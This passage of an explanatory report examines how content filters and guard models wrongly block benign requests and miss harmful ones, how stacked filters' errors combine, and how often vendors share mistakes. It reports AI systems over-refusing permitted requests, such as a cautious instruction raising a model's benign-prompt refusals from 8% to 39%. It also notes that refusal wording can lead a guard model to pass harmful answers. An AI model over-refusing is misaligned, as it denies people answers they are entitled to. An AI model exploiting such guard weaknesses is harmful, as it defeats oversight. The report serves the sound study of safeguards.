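Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Sentences that mentioned a minority neutrally made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Google's filter had particular trouble with sentences that described a hateful subject without endorsing it, which made up 35% of its false positives. Counter-speech, meaning replies that criticise hate, made up 6% to 9% of each filter's false positives. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's false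 positives but none of Google's or Perspective's.

These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a filter blocks counter-speech. If the dataset contained little counter-speech, a filter could flag all of it and counter-speech would still be a small share of its errors. The coding does show that all five filters sometimes block people arguing against hate.

Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the filter. The filters also missed hateful sentences that referred to their target indirectly or with an unfamiliar term. A filter that relies on identity words will tend to flag harmless sentences that contain those words and pass hateful ones that avoid them.

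Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The two readers thought 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful, and they were unsure about roughly another tenth of each. For OpenAI's misses, they disagreed with the label or were unsure in 30% of cases. They also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their agreement on false positives was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

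Small differences between vendors in the table therefore mean little, but the large ones are still meaningful. The readers disputed or doubted a fifth of the Google false positives they checked. Removing a fifth of that filter's false positives would still leave it flagging nearly half of the harmless text in Civil Comments.

### What a film plot can reveal about disability

Hate-speech datasets contain mostly short posts, but the filters in a stack also check the longer texts that AI models write. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tested filters on both kinds of text, from a collection of about 544,000 online comments and posts and about 24,000 longer texts. Most of the longer texts were summaries of films and television episodes, which the researchers counted as harmless if the film or episode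 had an age rating suitable for teenagers.

The team tested Perspective, the moderation APIs from Google and OpenAI, the guard model Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt published by Anthropic. For each of nine groups, they divided the false positive rate for texts about that group by the rate for all texts. A result of 1 means equal treatment, and 2 means the filter wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts overall. For systems that return scores, they compared the median scores of harmless texts in the same way.

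| System and measure | Disability: comments and posts | Disability: film plots and other longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, scores | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Perspective, scores | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI, scores | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| OpenAI, flags | 0.72 | 2.88 |
| Llama Guard, flags | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Claude, flags | 0.92 | 1.28 |

The only alarming ratio is 2.88, for OpenAI's API on the longer texts about disability (95% confidence interval 2.02 to 3.77). The API wrongly flagged about 3% of all the longer texts, so the ratio implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 9% of those about disability. Llama Guard flagged texts about disability less often than other texts in both collections.

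Proebsting and colleagues conclude that filters suppress speech about nearly every identity group more than other speech, but their results for disability are mixed. When they controlled for text length and other factors, speech about disability was more likely to be wrongly flagged or given a higher score in three of their six models and less likely in the other three.

The disability words themselves probably don't explain OpenAI's high ratio. When the team also tested very short phrases built from templates, with a different identity word in each, OpenAI's API never wrongly flagged a phrase about disability. OpenAI had trained its filter with similar templates, which may explain the lack of false flags.

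The plots are a more likely cause. Of the 693 longer texts about disability, 661 were summaries of films or television episodes, and many of OpenAI's false positives on the longer texts involved violence or sex. Texts about men had an even higher ratio, 5.05. If films about disabled characters contain more injury, violence or suicide than other films, the filter could flag them more often without reacting to disability. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

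They did find that filters were more likely to flag harmless texts about disability as self-harm. Their list of disability terms includes depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder as well as blindness and wheelchairs, so some overlap with self-harm is unsurprising. But two of the texts that OpenAI's API wrongly flagged look much like messages to a health app. One writer describes covering old scars with tattoos. The other urges someone with a wound to see a doctor before it gets infected and tells them that things can get better.

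Google's results need a different caution because its API scores texts for subjects such as health, religion and finance as well as for insults and violence, and the team used whichever score was highest. Texts about disability scored high for "Health", which may only reflect their subject. But an owner who blocked anything with a high score in any category would block these texts too, and a health app that did this could block the health content it was built for.

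Claude's false positive rate on the comments and posts was about 60%, the highest in the study. Part of this seems to come from a policy mismatch, because Claude's prompt included instructions to block misinformation and conspiracy theories, while the labellers had looked for toxic or hateful language. If Claude blocked a polite comment that promoted a conspiracy theory, that would count as a false positive even though Claude had followed its instructions. The test also provides little evidence about Anthropic's own classifiers, which are separate systems.

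### How much filters disagree about the same sentence

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems were OpenAI's moderation API, Mistral's moderation API, Perspective, and four general language models prompted to detect hate speech. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, and a hateful phrase, and many added a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so the researchers could compare how the systems treated identical statements about different people.

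The systems' average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.94 for Mistral's API to 0.51 for Perspective. Averages ranged from 0.97 to 0.59 for sentences about Christians and from 0.94 to 0.42 for sentences about "woke people". The 13 disability groups averaged 0.72, between sexual orientation at 0.82 and interest groups such as animal rights activists at 0.50. Scores for disability also varied more than those for race, gender or sexual orientation, so protection against hate seems to depend more on the choice of system when the target is disabled.

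The differences in scores exaggerate how much the systems' decisions would differ. Perspective's score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, while a general language model rates it on whatever scale the prompt sets. Two systems could return different scores and still block the same sentences if each had a suitable threshold. Average scores also can't show whether two filters fail on the same items, which matters more for a stack.

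Still, other research supports the basic finding. *xList-Hate* (2026), which proposes a checklist for detecting hate speech, cites earlier evidence that language models often disagree markedly about the same content.

Fasching and Lelkes also wrote neutral and positive sentences, which are more relevant to over-blocking. Some praised a group but used a slur for it, as in "All [slur] are great people." According to *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication at the researchers' own university, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's API treated the slur as harmful whatever the context. The other systems seemed to give more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment. This looks like more a difference in policy than in skill, since a vendor might reasonably decide to block every slur. A support group whose members reclaim such words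 would get very different results from the two approaches.

### A filter at work on Twitch

These researchers all sent texts straight to a filter or model, but Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter inside a working product in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*. The filter was AutoMod, which the live-streaming platform Twitch offers its streamers. It holds suspicious chat messages until a moderator allows or rejects them. The team set up streams that no other users could see. One bot posted more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod had held and why.

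With its discrimination filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and wrongly held about 16% of the harmless ones. On the two datasets of implicit hate, it caught 6% to 7%. Its disability filter caught 10.6% of the hateful comments about disabled people.

To test whether AutoMod was relying on slurs, the team took 110 hateful messages that it had missed and replaced each group's name with a slur. AutoMod then caught every one. It also judged each message in isolation. When the team sent 100 hateful messages, AutoMod held 35, and it held the same 35 when the team sent harmless messages between them.

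Twitch's rules allow people to use sensitive words in an empowering way. The team chose 20 sensitive words and phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences with them, many of them educational or supportive. Twitch's AutoMod held 89.5% of these sentences at the "some filtering" setting and 98.5% at the strictest. In one demonstration, it held "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but let through a message saying that trans students should have a separate class so that they wouldn't "gross me out".

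The researchers chose words they expected to cause trouble, and a language model wrote the sentences, so the 89.5% is not AutoMod's general false positive rate. The result does show that AutoMod fails to apply an exception in Twitch's own rules.

The audit also uncovered another layer of filtering. Some messages never appeared in the chat or in AutoMod's records. Most of them contained particular slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that a platform-wide blocklist removes such messages before they reach AutoMod. This earlier layer caught 55% of the hateful comments about sex, sexuality and gender, but only 6% of those about disability. Both layers belong to Twitch rather than to different vendors, but a streamer adjusting AutoMod would have no way of knowing about the earlier one. The researchers noticed it only because they had kept a list of everything they sent.

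### Thresholds, updates and vendors' answers

A company that uses one of these APIs may get better or worse results than the auditors did, because it can choose a different threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 83% but classified only 62% of the sentences correctly. It ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones fairly well, but the auditors' threshold was too high for this dataset.

Vendors give customers little help choosing thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues found detailed advice only for Perspective. OpenAI told customers to choose thresholds carefully but didn't explain how. Google warned customers not to rely on its scores "for reliability or accuracy" and disclaimed responsibility for business decisions based on them.

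The audits are also getting old. Hartmann and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated their main tests after about three months, so nothing important seems to have changed in that time. But Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not disclose when they had last updated their models, so customers could not easily tell whether an audit still applied.

Several of the products have also changed or differ from those in a typical stack. OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, a month after the audit ended. The Microsoft service in the audit sorted text into categories such as "offensive" and "sexually suggestive", which differ from those used by the filter on Azure's models. The Amazon service was Comprehend, not Guardrails. The exact error rates are therefore poor guides to current filters. The finding that filters rely on identity words is more durable, because it appeared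 in several vendors' products and in older research.

The vendors have said little publicly about these results. Shukla and colleagues sent Twitch their findings before publication. Hartmann and colleagues' paper includes no response from any of the five vendors. Jigsaw's general advice does discourage customers from letting Perspective make decisions without human review.

### From hate speech to a patient's question

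None of these datasets was designed to represent what patients ask. A filter's sexual category could block the question about sex after a spinal cord injury, but most of the audits measured hate. It's plausible that a classifier that flags harmless uses of "gay" would also flag harmless uses of words for body parts, because both errors come from relying on vocabulary instead of meaning. That is an analogy, though, and a vendor may have trained its sexual category on much better examples.

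Auditors also usually make about half of their test sentences hateful, whereas nearly everything people send to a health app is benign. Suppose an app receives 1,000 questions, 10 of them harmful, and its filter has the same error rates as Amazon's on Civil Comments, the best overall result in the table. It would catch about 9 of the harmful questions and block about 74 benign ones. Roughly nine out of ten blocks would be wrong, even though the filter was more than 90% accurate.

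A real request passes through more than one filter. The auditors sent each text directly to the moderation API they were testing, with no application around it. Proebsting and colleagues leave to future research how other apps build on these APIs and what their users experience as a result.

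## How do the errors of several filters combine?

A stack wrongly blocks at least as many benign requests as its most error-prone layer would alone, and at most the sum of what each layer would wrongly block. The total is lower when the filters wrongly block more of the same requests, but filters that also miss the same harmful content add little protection to one another. Most of the numbers below come from an invented example. The measurements cover medical tests, AI safeguards compared side by side, and experimental stacks, not commercial filters from different vendors.

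### Adding up wrongful blocks

Suppose a health app's provider filter wrongly blocks 4% of benign requests and its application filter wrongly blocks 5%. Out of 1,000 benign requests, the provider filter would block 40 and the application filter 50. The user gets no answer if either filter blocks, so the total might seem to be 90. But that counts some requests twice, because both filters would block them. The correct total is

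total = p₁ + p₂ − P(both)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates and P(both) is the share of benign requests that both filters would block. If the filters' errors are unrelated, P(both) is simply p₁ × p₂, which is 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%. That is 2 requests in 1,000, so the stack blocks 88 of them, or 8.8%.

Real filters' errors may well be related. Two filters that both react to words for body parts, for example, will tend to block the same questions. The error correlation, written φ (the Greek letter phi), measures this overlap. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To calculate it, take the actual overlap, subtract the overlap that chance alone would produce (p₁p₂), and divide the result by √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)), which puts it on a standard scale. Rearranging this gives

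P(both) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

In the example, the square root is about 0.043. If φ is 0.5, P(both) is 0.002 plus half of 0.043, or about 2.3%. The stack then blocks 4% + 5% − 2.3%, or about 6.7%, of benign requests.

The total can't be higher than 9%, because the overlap can't be less than zero. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the same upper limit for pairs of medical tests. The total also can't be lower than 5%, since the application filter blocks that much by itself. At this lower limit, the application filter also blocks every request that the provider filter blocks.

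Even then φ would be only about 0.89, because a filter that blocks 4% of requests and one that blocks 5% can't make identical errors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that φ therefore isn't directly comparable between pairs of filters with different error rates.

The example's rates are invented but plausible. A guard model described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in a test set built around alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models, and one of the better-balanced ones wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless prompts and missed nearly 10% of harmful ones.

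With three or more filters, knowing φ for every pair is no longer enough to calculate the total, which also depends on how many requests all of them would block. The calculation is easy only if the errors are independent, in which case the total is 100% minus the product of the shares that each layer lets through. Five layers that each wrongly block 4% of benign requests would together block 18.5%. Without assuming independence, the total could be anywhere from 4% to 20%.

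### Fewer false refusals, weaker protection

Harmful content gets through a stack only if every filter misses it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) explain in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that the usual argument for layering is that the miss rates multiply, which is true only if the layers fail independently. If the two filters in the example each miss 20% of harmful content and their errors are independent, 4% gets past both. If φ is 0.5, the formula for P(both) gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, which is three times as much.

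The table applies the formulas to 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. That makes 9,900 benign requests and 100 harmful ones.

| Overlap between the filters' errors | Benign requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| None at all | 891 (9%) | 0 |
| φ = 0 (independent) | 871 (8.8%) | 4 |
| φ = 0.25 | 765 (7.7%) | 8 |
| φ = 0.5 | 660 (6.7%) | 12 |
| φ = 0.75 | 554 (5.6%) | 16 |
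| As much as possible | 495 (5%) | 20 |

At φ = 0.5, the stack blocks 88 harmful requests and 660 benign ones, so 88% of its 748 blocks are wrong. With greater overlap, the stack blocks fewer benign requests but lets more harmful ones through. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the same trade-off in choosing a new layer. The drawback of a filter that differs from the others is that it refuses benign requests they would have allowed.

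A second filter still helps when its errors overlap with the first filter's. At φ = 0.5, adding the application filter to the provider filter cuts the number of missed harmful requests from 20 to 12. But it also adds 264 wrongful blocks, or 33 for each additional harmful request it stops, while the provider filter alone makes about 5 for each harmful request it stops. Whether the application filter is worth having depends on how much damage those 8 harmful requests would do and how badly the 264 people needed an answer.

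The table uses the same φ for both kinds of error, but real filters have one φ for benign requests and another for harmful ones. Ideally, an owner's filters would wrongly block the same benign requests but miss different harmful ones. This is mathematically possible, but an owner can't assume it, since two filters that rely on similar vocabulary could easily share both kinds of error.

Doctors face the same problem when they order two tests and investigate if either is positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined data on patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. The first test wrongly flagged 9.9% of the 1,299 patients without cancer. If the errors had been independent, at least one of the two tests would have flagged 18.9% of these patients, but the figure was 13.6% because the errors overlapped, which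 meant dozens fewer unnecessary referrals.

Repeating the test found no additional cancers. The first test detected 9 of the 10 cases, and the second missed the same patient, although independence would have predicted a detection rate of 99% for the pair. Ten cases are too few to show how well the pair would do in general, and repeating one test is more like stacking two copies of the same filter than combining filters from different vendors. Still, φ was 0.48 for the patients without cancer and 0.67 for those with it, so false positives and missed cases need separate measurements.

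AI safeguards can also make overlapping errors. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, including language models that judge whether an action is safe. Two of these judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed the same 1.1% of harmful actions, but they both missed the same 5.2%. The joint miss rate for one judge and a set of fixed text-matching rules was close to what independent errors would produce. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, so these figures don't show how the combinations would withstand a determined attacker.

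Few owners know φ for their own filters. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda, calls it a key unanswered question whether the protective layers around AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance. Until an owner measures the overlap, they can only estimate that the example's rate of wrongful blocks is between 5% and 9% and its miss rate is between 0% and 20%.

### Why removing a filter helps less than expected

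Suppose the owner of the health app gets complaints about false refusals and removes the application filter, which wrongly blocks 5% of benign requests. At φ = 0.5, the stack's false positive rate falls by only 2.7 percentage points, from 6.7% to 4%. The provider filter still blocks the rest of that 5%, so each filter masks some of the other's errors.

The 660 wrongful blocks in the example divide as follows:

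| Which filter would block the request | Benign requests | What would free them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the application filter | 264 | Changing the application filter |
| Only the provider filter | 165 | Changing the provider filter |
| Both | 231 | Changing both |

The owner can free the 264 requests without the provider's help. The other 396 need a change to the provider filter, which the owner may be unable to make. Similarly, correcting every error in the provider's filter would free only 165 requests in this app and leave 495 blocked. Each company could run an honest test, find that its own change achieves less than it hoped, and blame the other company's filter.

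Masking also distorts the owner's logs. If the application filter runs first, it blocks 495 of the 9,900 benign requests, and the provider filter receives only the remaining 9,405. It blocks 165 of those, so its false positive rate calculated from the logs is about 1.8%, when the real rate is 4%. If the owner then removes the application filter, the provider's wrongful blocks rise from 165 to 396. The owner could easily suspect that the provider had tightened its filter, although the filter had not changed.

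Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medicine. Whether a patient gets a second test often depends on the result of the first, and estimates that ignore this are generally biased.

A model's trained refusals can also mask a filter's errors. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a guard model checks requests before they reach another model. They found that when the guard refused fewer requests, the other model could make up much of the difference, so the total number of refusals was a poor measure of the guard's contribution. An operator can tell the two models' refusals apart from the responses alone, because the guard's fixed message replaces the other model's answer. But this doesn't show whether the other model would have refused a request that the guard blocked first, which the operator needs to know before removing the guard.

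Masking can also hide improvements. In Yang's experiment, an extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%. When Yang combined the improved rules with any three of the judges, the combination caught no more harmful actions than with the old rules, because the judges already caught the actions that the old rules had missed and the new ones detected. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a more accurate filter that makes no difference to a particular customer's stack.

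### Choosing between applications

If one app refuses a person's question, they can try another, so they go without an answer only if both refuse. Overlapping errors reduce false refusals within a stack, but between two apps they make it more likely that the person gets no answer.

Suppose there are two health apps, each with a 4% provider filter and a 5% application filter, and that different filters make independent errors. Each app then fails 8.8% of benign requests. How many requests fail in both apps depends on which filters they share:

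| What the two apps share | Benign requests that fail in both |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| The provider filter | 4.2% |
| The application filter | 5.2% |
| Both filters | 8.8% |

If the apps share a provider filter, the 4% of requests that it blocks will fail in both. Another 0.25% of the rest will fail both application filters, which brings the total to about 4.2%. Adding a third app with the same provider filter would barely help, because the total can never fall below 4%. With three entirely separate stacks, fewer than 0.1% of benign requests would fail in all three.

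*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines a "systemic failure" as a case where every decision-maker fails the same person. It measures how concentrated these failures are by dividing their actual rate by the rate that independent decisions would produce. For the two apps with a shared provider filter, this ratio is about 5.5, even though neither app is less accurate than before.

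Sharing a component doesn't always have this effect. In tests on three datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed more of the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and the method of adaptation mattered considerably. Two apps that use the same foundation model may therefore fail different people, particularly if their owners have configured the filters differently. But if both apps send the same text to the same filter at the same threshold, they will get the same decision.

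Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about shared algorithms. In their main example, 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. Ten people will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though a shared algorithm changes which ten.

This is a good argument about jobs, but it doesn't apply to filters, because answering one patient's question doesn't take an answer away from another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, using different algorithms would get more people hired. They dismiss this scenario for hiring because it assumes extra jobs, but it describes fairly accurately how filters work.

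In defending shared algorithms, they do make one point that applies here, which is that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm is responsible for the outcomes. If the provider in the example eliminated its filter's false positives, the share of benign requests that fail in both apps would immediately drop from 4.2% to 0.25%, without either app's owner doing anything.

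### When one layer changes what the next one receives

The formulas assume that each filter has a fixed error rate and judges a request the same way whatever the other layers do. In a working stack, one layer can change the text that reaches the next, so the combined false positive rate can exceed even the sum of the layers' individual rates when tested alone. For instance, when Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards, the stack refused 83% of a set of benign prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately.

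An application often adds instructions and retrieved documents to a user's question before sending it to the model. In May 2025, a developer described a system that answered questions from a collection of written procedures (*Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum). A user asked in Polish which types of capital relationship matter when a bank groups its credit risks. Azure's filter rated the prompt safe for hate, self-harm, sex and violence but blocked it as a jailbreak. Nothing in the question looks like an attempt to break a model's rules, so the filter may have reacted to the added instructions or documents. The developer didn't report testing the question alone, which would have helped show whether they caused the block.

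The log also shows that the system was on its fifth attempt at the question. Retrying can help when a server is overloaded, but sending the same text back to the same filter will usually produce the same block. If a provider counts flagged requests against a customer, as OpenAI does for high-risk requests, automatic retries could also make one false positive look like repeated misuse.

Masking personal data is another form of rewriting. If an application filter removes a patient's age or the name of a medicine, the model may refuse a question that it would otherwise have answered in full. The log would then show a trained refusal, even though the application filter caused it.

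An owner may tell the model in its instructions to be careful and to refuse anything harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an instruction of this kind with Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Adding it raised the model's refusal rate from 8% to 39% on 100 benign prompts, and from 16% to 86% on a separate sample of 400 prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusals. The instruction couldn't block prompts itself, so all the additional refusals came from the model. Current commercial models may react much less strongly, but owners can't assume that a cautious instruction won't lead to more refusals of benign requests.

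The list of forbidden subjects could also trigger a provider filter that checks the whole prompt, including the owner's instructions. If the list mentions suicide, self-harm and sexual content, the filter may flag those words even when the patient's question is about knee pain. An owner can check for this by sending a harmless question with and without the instructions.

**Later layers can treat a block notice as content.** If an application saves a block notice in the conversation as though the model had written it, the model and the filters will process it again with the next message. A notice that mentions self-harm could then get a harmless follow-up question blocked. The placeholder for a blocked image can cause similar confusion if the model treats it as the user's picture. The opposite error is also possible. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that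 refusal wording inside a harmful answer can lead a guard model to classify the answer as harmless.

Some applications switch to a second model when the first returns an error. If a content-filter block counts as an error, the request goes to a different provider's filter, so a benign request fails only if both filters block it. If each filter wrongly blocks 4% of benign requests, both would block 0.16% of them if their errors are independent and about 2.1% if their errors are correlated at φ = 0.5.

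But harmful content then needs to get past only one of the two filters. If each misses 20% of it, the pair lets through 36% if their errors are independent and 28% at φ = 0.5. An owner who set up the fallback to cope with server failures may not realise that it also weakens the filtering. Overlap between the filters' errors increases false refusals and improves protection here, the opposite of its effect in a stack.

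**Stacking defences can disable one of them.** *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences for AI agents' stored memories, first separately and then together. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the problem before the runs they reported. They warn that if the defence had failed without crashing the program, the output could have passed for a valid result.

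## Do filters from different vendors make the same mistakes?

Filters from different vendors make some of the same mistakes, but the overlap varies greatly between pairs, and whether two filters come from different companies is a poor predictor of it. The most direct evidence comes from side-by-side comparisons of guard models. One experiment measured false refusals in an assembled stack, but a single team ran every layer. None of the studies below gives the error correlation φ for two vendors' commercial filters on ordinary benign requests.

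### Three guard models on the same sentences

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran seven systems on about 308,000 English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Three of the systems were guard models of similar size: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which a research team made by fine-tuning a model from the French company Mistral. The paper describes the developers of these three models as organisations on three continents.

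The other four were pretraining filters, which AI developers use to remove unwanted text before they train a model on it. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language. A pretraining filter doesn't process users' requests, so it isn't a layer in a stack. But the word lists are useful for comparison, because a guard model that often gives the same result as a word list may be reacting to the same words.

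The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two systems agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Pair | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Sexual word list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Sexual word list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Sexual word list and Llama Guard | 0.25 |

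MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other much more than either did with Llama Guard. Both also agreed more with the sexual word list than with Llama Guard, even though the list flags any sentence containing one of its terms, whatever the context. Earlier research that the paper cites found that such lists remove sex education material and harmless mentions of body parts. The guard models agreed only weakly with the slur list and the two classifiers.

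These figures describe the filters' verdicts, while φ describes their errors. Two perfect filters would have a κ of 1 but make no errors. A high κ shows that two filters tend to flag the same sentences, but a person has to judge whether those flags are wrong.

The guard models differed more in what they flagged among the roughly 257,000 sentences that all four pretraining filters had passed. Each model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of these sentences. Intellectual property and privacy accounted for 69% of Llama Guard's flags, while "representation and toxicity" accounted for three quarters of MD-Judge's. Qwen3Guard's main categories were non-violent crime, politically sensitive topics, sexual content and unethical acts. Adding Llama Guard to a stack that already contains Qwen3Guard could therefore block answers on subjects that had never caused problems before.

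One of the sentences describes how doctors examine warts by scraping off a little rough skin. Llama Guard and MD-Judge passed it, but one of the pretraining classifiers flagged it. Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial" under unethical acts, a label the researchers counted as unsafe. If an owner treated that label the same way, Qwen3Guard alone would block the sentence.

### Mentions of transgender people, and what readers would keep

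All three guard models and the sexual word list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than sentences mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people.

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
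| Toxicity classifier (DOLMA) | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Abuse classifier (HateBERT) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, so the table doesn't mean that Llama Guard flags 38% of everything written about transgender people. Comparing the two columns is more informative. Three guard models with different developers and harm categories all had higher rates for transgender people, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. If the extra flags are mistakes, adding a second vendor's guard model would not correct them.

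But some of the difference may come from accurate flagging. Web pages that mention transgender people may include a larger share of pornography, which would raise the rates of both the word list and the guard models. The researchers didn't use matched pairs of sentences, which auditors of moderation APIs have used, so they can't separate the two explanations. Their figures for Central America have the same problem. The word list and Qwen3Guard each flagged 99% of those sentences, and Llama Guard flagged 96%. Rates that high suggest that the sample contained many similar sentences, perhaps sexual advertisements, so they are weak evidence of how the guard models treat the region in general.

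Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those the pretraining filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models had flagged. These figures probably overstate how often flags are mistakes, because the team deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. Obviously harmful text, which every system would flag, is therefore probably under-represented.

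The students' task also differed from that of a filter in an app. They weighed the harm of keeping a text in a model's training data against the harm of removing it, and recommended keeping some advertisements for escorts because removing them would make sex workers less visible. A homework app would have good reason to block the same text. The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but their κ was only 0.46. By that measure, the guard models MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other more than the students did, which shows that agreement between filters is weak evidence that they are right.

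### Image generators in 2024

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) found that image generators from several companies blocked the same harmless subjects. The study tested five models with 161 prompts each, mostly requests for realistic portraits of people who might face stigma. The models blocked or restricted 24% of the 805 attempts.

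At least one model restricted each of the six prompts about health. Four of the five models blocked a portrait of a person with syphilis, and four blocked one of a person with anorexia. Yet every model produced portraits of an assassin and a mafia boss.

"Four of five models" overstates how widely the vendors agreed, because three of the models came from one company, Stability AI. The other two were Midjourney, the only model that allowed the anorexia portrait, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which the researchers used through Microsoft's Image Creator. The four refusals therefore came from just two sources. DALL-E 3 may have been behind filters from both OpenAI and Microsoft, but the test couldn't show which company's filter had refused.

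The clearest mistake that all the vendors shared was that every model rejected every prompt containing "nude" or a word derived from it, even a request for a picture of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Prompts that asked for similar works of art without using the word were more likely to succeed. Riccio and colleagues concluded that the filters were probably matching keywords.

Vendors that blocked the same request sometimes did so at different stages. Midjourney rejected the prompts about menstruation and giving birth before generating an image, while other models generated an image and then withheld it. Users would see the same refusal in both cases, but developers would have to fix the prompt filter in one product and the image filter in the other.

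The team ran each prompt only once per model, and all of these products have since changed, so the percentages are of historical interest. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found much less agreement about finished images. LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, rated 34% of a set of images and their prompts unsafe. Google's ShieldGemma rated 25% unsafe, and human raters applying a written policy rated 24% unsafe. All three rated the same 9% unsafe. If their verdicts had been independent, the overlap would have been about 2%, and the most it could have been was 24%. Some of the overlap must come from images that really are unsafe. The classifiers also all missed many of the images that a more diverse group of raters considered biased.

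### What language models' errors suggest about filters

Researchers have measured shared errors among language models on a much larger scale than among filters, many of which are language models themselves.

*FalseReject* (2025), a collection of prompts for studying excessive refusals, compares trained refusals across seven models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. For smaller or openly available models, such as Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, the overlap exceeded 80%. These percentages can't be converted into φ without each model's overall refusal rate. An overlap of 67% would be far above chance if Claude refused 5% of all the prompts, but close to chance if it refused 60%.

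In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

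Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. A shared architecture added about 8 points on the larger leaderboard. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

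More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. If the same is true of filters, competing products will share a larger proportion of their mistakes as they improve. They would also make fewer mistakes, so users could still be better off.

This measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it doesn't transfer directly to filters. A filter can only block or pass, so two filters that are both wrong about a text always agree. For a stack, the important measure is how often both filters are wrong about the same text.

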